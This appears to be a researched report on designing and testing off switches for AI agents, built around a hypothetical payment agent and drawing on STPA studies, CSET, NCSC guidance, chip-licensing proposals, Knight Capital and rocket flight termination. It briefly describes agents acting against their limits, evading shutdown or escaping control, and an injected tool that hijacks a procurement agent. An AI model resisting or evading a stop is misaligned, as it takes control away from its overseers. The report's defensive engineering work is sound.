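| Stopping does harm | The agent halts after sending a batch of payments but before recording them, and would pay them again on restarting | A stop leaves a complete record of every payment sent |
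| It ends too soon | An administrator restores the agent's access while faulty invoices are still in the queue | Access stays off until someone has checked the queue |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. This includes cases where someone gives the right order in time but it doesn't work, for instance because the agent has already sent the payment instruction, as Gulf News also points out.

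### STPA applied to AI coding agents

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a generic AI company that lets a coding agent work on the company's own software. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They identify six losses and eight hazards, and map three controllers: the engineer who uses the agent, the safety and security team, and the agent itself. The engineer and the safety team can each kill a running copy of the agent.

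In their entries for the kill command, an engineer might fail to use it when the agent stops responding, or use it only after the agent has refused several commands. An engineer might also kill an agent that is working normally or only seems to have stopped responding. The safety team might act only after the agent has produced something harmful. Carlucci and colleagues left blank the cells for a stop that ends too soon, which is reasonable if killing a program is a single event. But a credential suspension lasts until somebody lifts it, so the payment firm has to fill in that cell.

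Some of the listed causes delay a stop, such as a slow approval procedure or an alert that gets lost among routine messages. Others prevent a stop from working even when someone orders it in time. For example, the shutdown may need the agent's cooperation, a program the agent started may keep running, or a stored credential may still work after an administrator has changed the permissions. The list also includes false alarms, which can make people less willing to stop the system the next time.

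One group of constraints covers shutdown and rollback, which means returning a system to an earlier state. The company must never set up the agent in a way that prevents a safe rollback or an emergency shutdown. If the company finds it has done so, it must restore both abilities before the agent takes any further action that matters for safety. If harm has already resulted, the company must shut down or isolate the agent another way, such as by revoking its credentials or cutting its network connection, and redesign the setup before using it again.

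An ordinary firm could break these rules without noticing. Suppose the payment agent shared a bank credential with the payroll system. Cancelling the credential would stop the wrong payments but also everyone's wages, so the person on duty would hesitate. A separate credential for the agent takes very little effort to set up and lets that person stop the payments without affecting wages.

The researchers also used a companion method to examine what AI companies publish about their safety arrangements. They found a named role with the power to allow temporary internal use of a model before its audit was complete, but no matching role with the power to restrict use. The paper acknowledges that the companies may have such a person without saying so. A review body can check whether its own map also lacks a role with the power to restrict a system, since the power to expand one is usually easier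 to find.

The study used public documents and no operational data, and it neither confirmed that the hazards occur in practice nor ranked them. A language model generated about 250 possible causes, and a separate copy of the model grouped them into about thirty types, so the list may have gaps even though the researchers checked it. Other analysts might also have reached different results. The paper is good evidence that STPA can generate specific questions about a stop command, but it does not show that answering them prevents accidents. A firm that applies the method to its own system can do better, because it can check each entry against its logs and rank the hazards by the harm they would cause.

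### Removing a power, adding a guardrail or relying on people

Once the body has its constraints, it has to choose how to meet them. Machinery designers follow a fixed order: they remove the hazard if they can, guard against whatever remains, and rely on people last. Removing a blade is safer than guarding it, because somebody can take the guard off. The stop button belongs to the last step, in line with the European rule that makes it a backup.

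With software, removing a hazard usually means removing a permission. Carlucci and colleagues would revoke any permission an agent does not need for its current task before the agent can use it. The payment agent can pay invoices without permission to change bank details. A forged letter about a new account is a familiar fraud, and an agent that acted on one would send every later payment for that supplier to the thief. Gulf News also treats deciding what an AI system may do as the first safeguard.

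A firm that stops the agent from changing suppliers' bank details is still at risk, because a clerk then has to make the changes and a good forgery can fool a clerk too. But the clerk handles only a few changes a day and has time to call the supplier on a number already on file.

Guardrails come next. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use STPA to work out which ones an agent needs. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a work meeting because of a medical appointment and then reveals the nature of the appointment to colleagues. They would put a separate program between the agent and its tools to check each action before it happens, so that the agent cannot skip the check. The program applies four kinds of rule, which could look like this for the payment agent:

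- **Block:** any payment to an account that is not on the verified list.
- **Require:** an entry in the ledger for every payment sent.
- **Allow:** payments of up to $10,000 that match an approved order.
- **Ask a person:** all other payments.

The last group has to stay small because, as Doshi and colleagues warn, people who receive too many requests begin to approve them out of habit. If one payment in twenty needed approval, the supervisor would receive a request every minute. If one in two hundred did, the supervisor would receive six an hour and have time to read each invoice.

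The evidence for this design comes from a formal model of the calendar agent. An analysis program searched the possible sequences of actions up to a set length. It quickly found sequences that leaked private information when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. The agent could still reschedule events and notify people under the rules. The researchers had not yet built the checking program for a working agent. The rules also depend on accurate labels, so an account wrongly marked as verified would pass.

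A daily cap on the agent's spending works better if it covers only unusual payments, such as those to accounts that the firm verified within the past month. A $200,000 cap on total spending would halt ordinary work after a hundred average payments, and a cap high enough for a normal day would let through far more than the firm can afford to lose.

An off switch hardly matters if the agent's permissions are narrow enough. Suppose the agent could only prepare payments, and a clerk released them each afternoon. If a fault produced a bad list, the clerk could refuse to release it before any money was lost, and close the program normally. But the agent gets through 1,200 payments an hour, far more than a clerk can read, so the clerk would soon release them without checking. Having a clerk release payments suits a firm with a few dozen invoices a day, or the small share of payments that are large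 or unusual.

The firm needs both narrow permissions and an off switch when the agent could still do too much harm with the powers it must keep. Suppose the agent may pay only verified suppliers and needs approval for any payment over $10,000. A fault in the ledger then marks paid invoices as unpaid, so the agent pays them again. Each repeat payment matches an order and passes every check, but a hundred of average size use up the whole $200,000. The rules won't stop these payments, so someone must be able to stop the agent.

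A system needs a guardrail, not just an off switch, when a single action can do the damage. One wrong payment of $300,000 would lose the firm more than it can bear before anyone could react. Only a limit on the size of each payment, or approval beforehand, can prevent that loss.

Reviewers can settle many cases with a rough estimate. They assume that one guardrail has failed and that the agent takes the most expensive action its remaining permissions allow, then estimate how much the firm would lose before someone noticed. If the firm could bear that loss, an ordinary shutdown is enough. If not, the system needs an off switch. If no person could use the switch in time, the system needs an automatic stop or fewer permissions.

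Whatever the body decides, the agent's permissions tend to expand again over time. Carlucci and colleagues describe how exceptions could accumulate over months, each of them sensible, while the review requirements stay the same. They inferred this from how the parts of the system depend on one another rather than observing it at a company, but it is easy to imagine at the firm. Sooner or later a clerk will be on leave, and the finance department will ask to let the agent update bank details after all. The body should treat that request as a new case.

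For now, the body removes the agent's power to change bank details, adopts the four kinds of rule and requires an off switch. It still has to decide where between the agent and the bank the switch should act.

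## The levels at which a system can be stopped

A payment by an AI agent can be stopped at many points between the agent's decision to pay and the bank's transfer, and the choice of point determines what else stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls these points intervention levels. They range from the hardware that runs an AI system to the software and communications through which it acts. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical control to stop the system there. An intervention owner may be neither the system's developer nor the organisation that owns the system.

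Each level also allows both narrow and broad actions. The owner of a network can block one address or cut the connections between many. The table's order from narrow to broad is therefore approximate. For example, blocking one address may disrupt less than closing a customer's account.

| Level | What halts | What may keep running | Who controls it | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One permission or credential | Actions that need it | The agent, with its other access | The organisation's administrator or the service that issued it | Anything that shares the credential |
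| Tool connection | New actions through that tool | The agent's other tools, and jobs the tool has already accepted | Whoever runs the connector | Other agents that use the connector |
| The agent's process | New decisions by that copy of the agent | Queued and scheduled work, and other copies | The team that runs the agent | Tasks it has half finished |
| The customer's account with a model provider | The customer's use of that provider's models | Queues and programs that no longer need the model | The customer and the provider | The customer's other AI products |
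| The model service | The provider's model, for every customer | Copies on other firms' machines | The provider | All the model's customers |
| The network | Traffic over the blocked connections | Work inside the isolated machines, and requests already sent | The organisation for its own network, internet carriers beyond it | Everything else on those connections |
| Chips or servers | Computing on those machines | Copies elsewhere | The data-centre operator | Other work on the same machines |
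| The whole data centre | All computing on the site | Copies elsewhere, or the site itself if it has backup power | The operator, or the electricity company for the grid supply | Every other customer on the site |

### Credentials and tools

Revoking a credential is usually the least disruptive stop, but its effect depends on how often the connected service checks the credential. Some services check a program's permissions only when it connects. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from five countries warn that an intruder can exploit permissions that have gone out of date since the check. For the same reason, a faulty agent could keep working after an administrator revokes its access. The agencies recommend checking permissions at every request. Reviewers should ask the supplier of each connected service whether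 the service does this and, if not, how long an open session can continue after a credential is revoked.

Organisations should also find all of an agent's credentials. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that, for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), these include digital keys, open logins and the permissions that one service gives a program to act on another. The NCSC advises giving each agent its own identity and credentials with the shortest workable lifetime. It also suggests a proxy, an intermediate program that adds the credential to each request without showing it to the agent. This makes the agent simpler to stop, because an administrator can remove the credential from the proxy and the agent has no copy.

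Cutting off one tool is sometimes enough, if staff know which tool is causing the harm. The five countries' agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. Staff could disconnect the tool and leave the agent working if they had traced the problem to it. If they knew only that payments were wrong, it would be better to revoke the agent's access to payments, which works whichever tool is responsible.

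### The agent's process

In interim advice of 20 August 2026, published after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC told organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately. It added that, as well as ending the agent's process, this may require restricting the agent's network access and interrupting its communications with the infrastructure that runs the model.

An agent can start other agents to handle parts of a task, and each may run as a separate process. Staff who end the first process may not know that the others exist. The five countries' agencies recommend a register of authorised agents, which staff regularly compare with the agents actually running. Services then refuse any agent or key not on the register, so an unknown agent loses its access even if nobody can find its process.

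According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also recommends separating, where possible, the program that executes the agent's steps, the infrastructure that supports it, and inference (running the trained model to produce its output). Staff can then cut the links between these parts one at a time. If everything runs on a single server alongside other business software, they may have to choose between leaving the agent on and shutting down the server. Cutting the link to the model stops the agent from receiving new decisions, unless someone has configured the program to switch to a spare model when the first stops responding.

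### The customer's account and the model service

Most organisations rent their models from a provider, so part of the off switch is in the provider's product. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All four let customers control access, limit the rate of requests and restrict which tools a model may call. Depending on the provider, these controls can apply to a whole organisation, a project, a role or a single key.

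A customer that gives each agent its own project or key can stop one agent without stopping the rest. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the digital-security company DigiCert recommends this approach for Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. He suggests listing all the agents, giving each an identity, and using the platform's existing controls to revoke an agent's access to particular resources.

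The provider can also restrict or stop a system. Anthropic's documented responses to a breach of its usage policy include slowing, suspending and ending a customer's access. A firm could therefore lose its agent through the provider's decision, which is another reason to plan how the work would continue without it.

Rate limits are less useful for stopping an agent than they look. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute, and its fourth tier allows 4,000. If the payment agent needed two requests for each of its 20 payments a minute, it would make 40 requests a minute and could send wrong payments at full speed within even the lowest limit. The firm could set a much lower limit, but that would be a guardrail, and it would slow correct payments as well as wrong ones.

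Ansari found that 15 of the 20 control mechanisms he examined already have a technical basis in commercial products, but this does not mean they would stop a particular agent reliably. He assigned the ratings himself, and a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. He also concludes that the mechanisms are ready only where the organisation running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Further training can remove the controls inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist, which is another reason to put the off switch in the platform rather than the model.

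A provider can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026, but copies may remain outside its control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a model, trains it further and runs it on rented machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but the developer has no technical means of stopping that copy. Reviewers should find out where their own model runs before they assume its developer could stop it.

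### The network and the data centre

A network stop is easy if the organisation prepared for one when it installed the agent. The NCSC recommends denying network access by default and allowing only the connections the agent needs. If those connections all pass through one gateway, an administrator can close them together. An agent with open access to the internet is harder to cut off, because somebody has to find and block every path during the emergency.

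The strictest level on the NCSC's four-level scale of network restrictions allows no external network, and the model runs locally. The agent has little opportunity to do harm elsewhere, but staff cannot stop it by cutting an outside connection. They have to stop the process or the machine itself.

Beyond the organisation's own network, internet carriers, exchanges and the companies that house servers have control. Colgan and colleagues point out that isolating a data centre would involve many private parties, and that missing a single path would be a problem.

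Colgan and colleagues put disconnection from the electricity grid last in a sequence of six responses to an AI system that has escaped control, because it is the least precise and the most costly. It may also fail to stop the computers. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

Disconnection can also cause trouble on the grid. In *What Happens To The Power Grid*, da Costa reports that 60 data centres in Northern Virginia, together drawing 1,500 megawatts, dropped off the grid at once in July 2024. Grid operators had to rebalance the supply urgently.

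*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) covers the narrower option of unplugging particular AI chips or servers while the operator leaves the rest of the site running. Shutting down the whole site would require cutting both the main and backup power supplies, and would harm any important non-AI computing there, which is a good reason to house AI and non-AI computing separately. A firm that rents a few servers will almost never be able to close the site, but it shouldn't need to, because it can ask the operator to switch off the servers it rents.

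### Off switches built into chips

Some researchers want to put the off switch inside the chips that run AI. Their concern is mainly with stolen or smuggled chips and with dangerous AI development, where the people who hold the hardware may not want to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes placing thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each chip. Every block controls some simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has permission:

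1. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits and adds to its stored usage allowance.
4. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work.

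The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so the design is a dead man's switch. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, behind shielding and without an internet connection.

The design uses many blocks to defeat tampering, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this with a design that puts enforcement in one extra processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The single processor is easier to protect physically, but if an attacker defeats it, the whole scheme fails.

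No organisation can rely on Petrie's switch yet. He presents a design and analyses possible attacks, but reports no working chip. The blocks would use standard components, but the leading chip designers would have to cooperate. New hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer still. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that could be deployed sooner because it would run on the security hardware of existing chips, though he considers it more vulnerable to a sophisticated physical attack. Nvidia launched a product called Sentry in September 2026, but it serves a different purpose from licensing the chip. IT Brew describes it as hardware-level protection that aims to monitor and quarantine agents.

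Critics object that such a switch could be misused. HotHardware's article *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, about an earlier proposal for licensed chips, suggests that hackers might target the switch or that repressive governments might use it against projects they dislike. Castro (2024), in *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, argues that users in the US and abroad would worry about the US government shutting down their computing unilaterally. He adds that the cost could make American chips less competitive.

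Petrie's own analysis of attacks shows that concern about hackers is reasonable. Someone who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and someone who stole the keys could keep chips running without permission. He would store backup keys in several places, use different keys for different batches and require several independent parties to sign each licence. Licences would last for days so a broken connection would not stop legitimate work.

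These measures offer less protection against abuse by governments. Suppose that three of five parties must sign each licence. A thief then needs three keys to keep the chips running, but any three parties can halt every chip by refusing to sign. If all five must sign, one refusal is enough. Requiring more signatures therefore makes theft harder and an abusive shutdown easier. Petrie suggests national regulators or the members of an international agreement as authorisers but leaves the choice open. Castro's objection is mostly about that choice. An organisation that one day buys licensed chips should find out who can refuse the licence, because those parties will be able to stop its work.

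For the payment agent, the matter is simpler. A chip whose licence has days left would go on running while the agent kept paying.

### Placing the payment agent's off switch

Suppose the agent puts payments in a queue, and separate software sends them from there to the bank. A fault makes the agent pay invoices twice. By the time the supervisor notices, 60 payments are waiting. The agent takes three minutes to queue that many, and at an average of $2,000 each, they total $120,000.

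If the supervisor ends the agent's process, no new payments join the queue, but the payment software still sends the 60 already in it. The agent's screen shows no activity while this happens. Gulf News warns about this kind of false reassurance from a quiet dashboard.

If the supervisor instead revokes the agent's payment credential, and the payment software needs that credential for every payment, the queue stops too. If the bank has accepted 15 of the 60 payments by then, the other 45, worth $90,000, stay in the queue. The accepted 15, worth $30,000, may still go through, so somebody has to ask the bank what it can recall. If the payment software used its own credential, revoking the agent's would leave the queue running, and the supervisor would also need a way to hold the queue.

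A broader stop would not necessarily work better. Closing the firm's account with the model provider would halt the agent and the drafting assistant, if they shared the account, but queued payments would still go to the bank. Blocking the firm's whole connection to the bank would stop the queued payments, but also wages and every payment clerks make by hand.

An organisation should put the off switch at the narrowest level that halts the harm, and back it with a broader one that does not depend on the first or on the system's cooperation. Feldgoise and colleagues likewise advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive mechanism, or combination of mechanisms, that will halt an incident. The five countries' agencies support having a backup, recommending several overlapping controls so that an organisation never relies on just one.

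For this firm, the first switch is the agent's payment credential, provided that revoking it also stops the queue. As a backup, the firm could arrange for its bank to refuse all electronic instructions from the firm when a named employee calls. That would disrupt wages and other payments, but the firm can accept this because it would use the backup only if the first switch had failed. It has to make the arrangement beforehand and find out how quickly the bank would act.

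Two switches count as one if the same failure disables both. For example, if an administrator controls the credentials and the network gateway from the same account, anyone who locks the administrator out disables both switches. Or if the credential system is reachable only over the office network, staff who cut the network first can no longer revoke credentials. Reviewers can look for such connections by assuming that one account, supplier or network has failed and asking which switches would still work.

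Capable agents have acted against limits that people set for them, so neither switch should require the agent to read a message, finish a step or report that it has stopped. The supervisor should confirm the stop from the bank's records.

The right level also depends on what has gone wrong. Feldgoise and colleagues note that blocking an address or an account may stop someone who is misusing a commercial model, while an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader stops and much more coordination. If a thief had copied the payment credential, ending the agent's process would not stop the thief, but revoking the credential would. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest establishing where an incident is coming from, which stop would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that stop and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. A firm can answer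 most of this in advance by recording each stop's side effects and its owner's name and telephone number in the agent's register entry.

The five countries' agencies would probably not have approved this agent, since they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A firm that uses an agent for riskier or more sensitive tasks should at least know that both of its switches can stop the agent from moving money.

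### Protecting the off switch

An attacker can abuse an off switch by disabling it or by using it to halt legitimate work. The agent must not be able to do either, so TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* puts the switch on a separate control system, outside the software in which the model makes its decisions. The agent's account should also be unable to change its own permissions or write to the logs that staff would use to check a stop. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in how technical controls are configured, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on them.

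People outside the firm may want to use the switch too. A criminal could call the bank, pretend to be the supervisor and halt the firm's payments, perhaps to extort money. To check who is calling, the bank can call back on a number it already holds, which takes about a minute.

Inside the firm, the account that stops the agent should be able to remove access but not restore it. Someone who stole that account could then interrupt payments for a while, but could not turn a suspended agent back on. The separation also lets the firm make stopping easy without making restarting equally easy. But the person on duty should not need a second employee to unlock the switch.

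### The objection that AI has no single switch

Some security specialists think the discussion starts from a false premise. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch was "near impossible to implement today" and compared the idea to shutting down the internet globally. Smith (2026), in the opinion article *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, says the kill switch is no longer viable, though containment still is.

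The objection defeats any promise to stop AI in general, because models run on many firms' machines and nobody owns all the places where a copy might be. It also defeats a more modest claim that suppliers and managers may be tempted to make, that one button will end everything an agent has set in motion. For example, the button would not stop payments that the bank has already accepted.

An organisation can still stop what it runs itself. The payment firm issues the agent's credentials, controls its own network and has a contract with the bank. It can use all three to stop the agent without having to reach any other copy of the model. Rebholz similarly advises organisations to control their own agents and keep outside agents out of their systems. Hugging Face did the latter when it stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

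The objection is strongest for a system that avoids being stopped and may have access its operator does not know about. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. A review body should not certify that an off switch would work against such a system just because a password has been revoked. For the payment agent, it can record that staff are able to cut the agent off from the firm's bank account even if the agent keeps running. This claim is narrower, and staff can check it.

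## Whether a person can act in time

The payments supervisor can cut the agent off from the firm's bank account, but this only helps if it happens before the wrong payments total $200,000. A manual off switch passes the test when

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out the stop < time budget.

The time budget runs from the start of a fault until its harm becomes unacceptable or irreversible. If people need longer than that to act, the organisation has to speed them up, lengthen the budget or let a machine do the stopping.

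### Measuring the times

The time a person has to act depends on the system, so engineers can often calculate it in advance. *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009) uses a computer model of a nuclear plant to estimate how long operators have to prevent damage to the core. For the payment agent, the firm need only divide the loss it can bear by the rate of payment.

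The time to detect runs from the start of the fault until somebody on duty notices it. It is easy to underestimate because it includes any lag in the data and any time the supervisor spends on other work. A firm can measure it by planting a harmless fault without warning and timing how long staff take to report it.

Decision time starts when the evidence appears on the screen. In commercial rocket launches, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses, a safety officer may have to destroy a rocket that strays. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) measures the delay from the moment the displays show a violation to the moment the officer starts the abort. The figure should come from studies of officers responding to simulated malfunctions, with noisy data and different kinds of failure. Officers typically take longer if the flight looked normal until then, and a supervisor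 whose agent has worked properly for six months is likely to be slower for the same reason.

The time to carry out the stop ends when the harm ends, which may be well after somebody presses the button. The FAA, for example, counts until the rocket's thrust reaches zero. For the payment agent, the time ends when no more wrong payments can leave the queue.

Average response times can mislead because they hide the slowest responses. Suppose the firm runs ten drills against a five-minute limit. Eight take three minutes and two take nine, so the average is 4.2 minutes and the off switch seems to pass, even though two of the ten drills overran the limit by four minutes. An older launch rule, printed with the FAA's *Flight hazard area analysis* (2012), required operators to calculate the spread of delays as well as the average, including the variation in how quickly people respond.

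Reviewers should use the slowest plausible time for each step, because the delays often have the same cause and so occur together. A tired deputy working alone at night may be slow to notice the fault, slow to decide and slow to find the right screen. It is best to time drills from start to finish, including some at awkward hours.

Even a realistic drill leaves things out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on what plant operators do by hand after a fire distinguishes between feasible and reliable actions. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that operators can diagnose the problem and act in the time available. To be reliable, it also needs extra time for whatever the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff valve wheel or a slower crew. Operators should also have time to recover from a first mistake. A drill in an office might miss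 other delays, such as an expired password.

The NRC expects much more rigorous analysis when the task is complicated and operators have tens of minutes at most, and it accepts that a simple pass-or-fail assessment may be impossible in those cases. Many software faults leave less time than that. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the times involved. According to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, an earlier edition gave criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform an action or whether it had to be automatic, which a review body also has to decide.

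### The payment agent fails the test

The agent makes 20 payments a minute, averaging $2,000, so it pays out $40,000 a minute. If a fault makes every payment wrong, losses reach the $200,000 limit in five minutes. In the firm's slowest plausible case, the supervisor takes three minutes to notice, four to decide and one to revoke the credential and stop the queue. The agent pays out $320,000 in those eight minutes, so the off switch works as intended but too late to keep losses within the limit.

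If the supervisor could decide in one minute instead of four, the total time would be five minutes, which leaves no margin. An alert that cut detection to 30 seconds would not be enough by itself, because the total would be five and a half minutes. The firm would need both improvements to get the total down to two and a half minutes.

It could lengthen the budget instead, by slowing the agent or by holding each payment for 15 minutes before it goes to the bank:

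| Arrangement | Time budget | Time needed to stop | Wrong payments that leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 5 minutes | 8 minutes | $320,000 |
| Half the rate | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | $160,000 |
| 15-minute hold, and the stop cancels the queue | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | None |
| 15-minute hold, but the stop halts only the agent | 20 minutes | Agent stops after 8 minutes, queue does not | $320,000 |

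Halving the agent's payment rate passes the test only if detection still takes three minutes. At the original rate, the agent makes 60 payments in that time. If the supervisor notices the fault because 60 unusual payments have piled up, the slower agent will take six minutes to reach that number. The total response time then rises to 11 minutes, and the off switch fails again. Slowing the agent works if an automatic check runs every three minutes regardless of volume.

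The hold also helps only if somebody examines the payments while they are waiting. If the supervisor learns of errors only from the bank's records, the eight minutes begin when the first wrong payment leaves, and the firm still loses $320,000.

With that condition met, the hold is the better choice. The $2,000 figure is only an average, and the agent may pay up to $10,000 without asking anyone. A fault that repeated only the largest invoices could send out $200,000 in a minute. Halving the rate would extend the budget to only two minutes, and the supervisor needs eight. The hold would give the supervisor 16. Suppliers will hardly notice a 15-minute delay in payment, but the same delay would make a share-trading agent useless.

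### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The lack of time to act has cost the most in share trading. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost over $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out what happened in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

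The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Over the preceding days, Knight had been installing new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had switched the old function on, so customers' orders activated the function when the market opened. The function used to count the shares it bought or sold and stop when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders to the market and traded more than 397 million shares.

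In the hour and a half before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Almost as soon as trading began, senior staff saw a symptom of the problem, a large position growing in an account that normally held trades the system could not match. The orders still continued for most of an hour.

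Their tools made the decision harder. The monitoring program gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when volumes were high. The account mixed positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from. Above all, Knight had no procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those too.

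Knight's loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though this figure is rough because the final loss depended on what Knight got for its unwanted shares. It suggests that a rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have saved most of the money. Knight lost most of its time deciding what to do, so a faster button would have made little difference.

Even a well-drilled team would have been too slow to prevent a large loss. The account had a position limit of $2 million, but nobody had linked it to an automatic control. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short. If those positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed the limit within the first second, too quickly for a person to respond but not for a program that could refuse the next order.

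### Limits, kill functions and trading halts

US regulators had already required such a program. The SEC's market access rule was adopted in November 2010 and began to apply in July 2011, a year before Knight's loss. Brokers must have controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that look wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others. The chief executive must certify the controls every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to SEC (2013).

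Knight had reviewed its controls against the rule and concluded that they complied. It had largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A review body can make the same mistake with an off switch if it tests the button but doesn't compare how long a person would need to act with how quickly the system could cause harm.

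European rules add a manual stop. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of European Union rules that the UK kept after leaving, requires investment firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, information that Knight's staff needed. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, stresses that a firm must be able to cancel its orders on every trading venue it uses.

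This kill function cancels only orders that have not yet traded. It would not have reversed the about four million trades that Knight's router completed, and the router would have kept sending new orders until somebody disconnected it. The function is useful for cancelling the orders a faulty program has left in the market, but the firm also has to disconnect the program.

Trading venues have a kill function of their own. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), in the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, a venue can cancel a member's orders when the member asks and is technically unable to delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. The venue's kill function is a broader backup that still works when the firm's own systems have failed.

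The broadest stop is a market-wide trading halt. In the United States, trading in all shares pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%, unless it is late in the afternoon. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Software measures the fall, and people use the pause to find out what is happening. The pauses took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Knight's fault would not have triggered one, because it moved some individual shares by more than 10% but barely moved the market as a whole. A market-wide halt protects investors from a general panic, so a firm still needs limits that respond to its own losses.

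### Rockets that stop themselves

Rocket launches have gone further than share trading, since US ranges largely no longer rely on a person to stop a rocket. A flight control officer used to watch each launch from the ground, ready to send a destruct command if the rocket strayed towards people. Because the command took time to arrive, the officer had only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*, an article in the trade magazine Mobility Engineering. An officer deciding that quickly could destroy a rocket that was working properly.

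The FAA divides the delay into hardware, software, communication and human parts. The human part is usually the largest and varies considerably. Hardware delays are typically under a second, so better radios would have saved little time.

The replacement is a box on the rocket that compares satellite and inertial navigation data with a set of rules and ends the flight if the rocket breaks one. Spaceflight Now's *Auto-destruct system seen as a key to ramping up launch tempos* says that it first served as the main destruct system on a SpaceX Falcon 9 in February 2017, after several launches in "shadow" mode as a backup. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System (AFTS)* (2019) reports that removing the officer saves three to five seconds. Flight limits can therefore be wider, because planners no longer have to end a flight early to leave time for a person to react. The change also saved money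 on radar and command stations, so safety was not the only motive.

People still make the important decisions, but they make them before the launch. They write the rules and decide where the rocket may fly. They then check that the right rules are on board, the range is clear and the weather is suitable before permitting the launch. On launches that use the system, they cannot intervene during the flight because the ground transmitters cannot destroy the rocket, as a safety chief explains in Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety*. Afterwards, they investigate any accident. Crewed flights need more caution. NASA adds requirements for crew safety and certifies each flight separately, according to its *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024).

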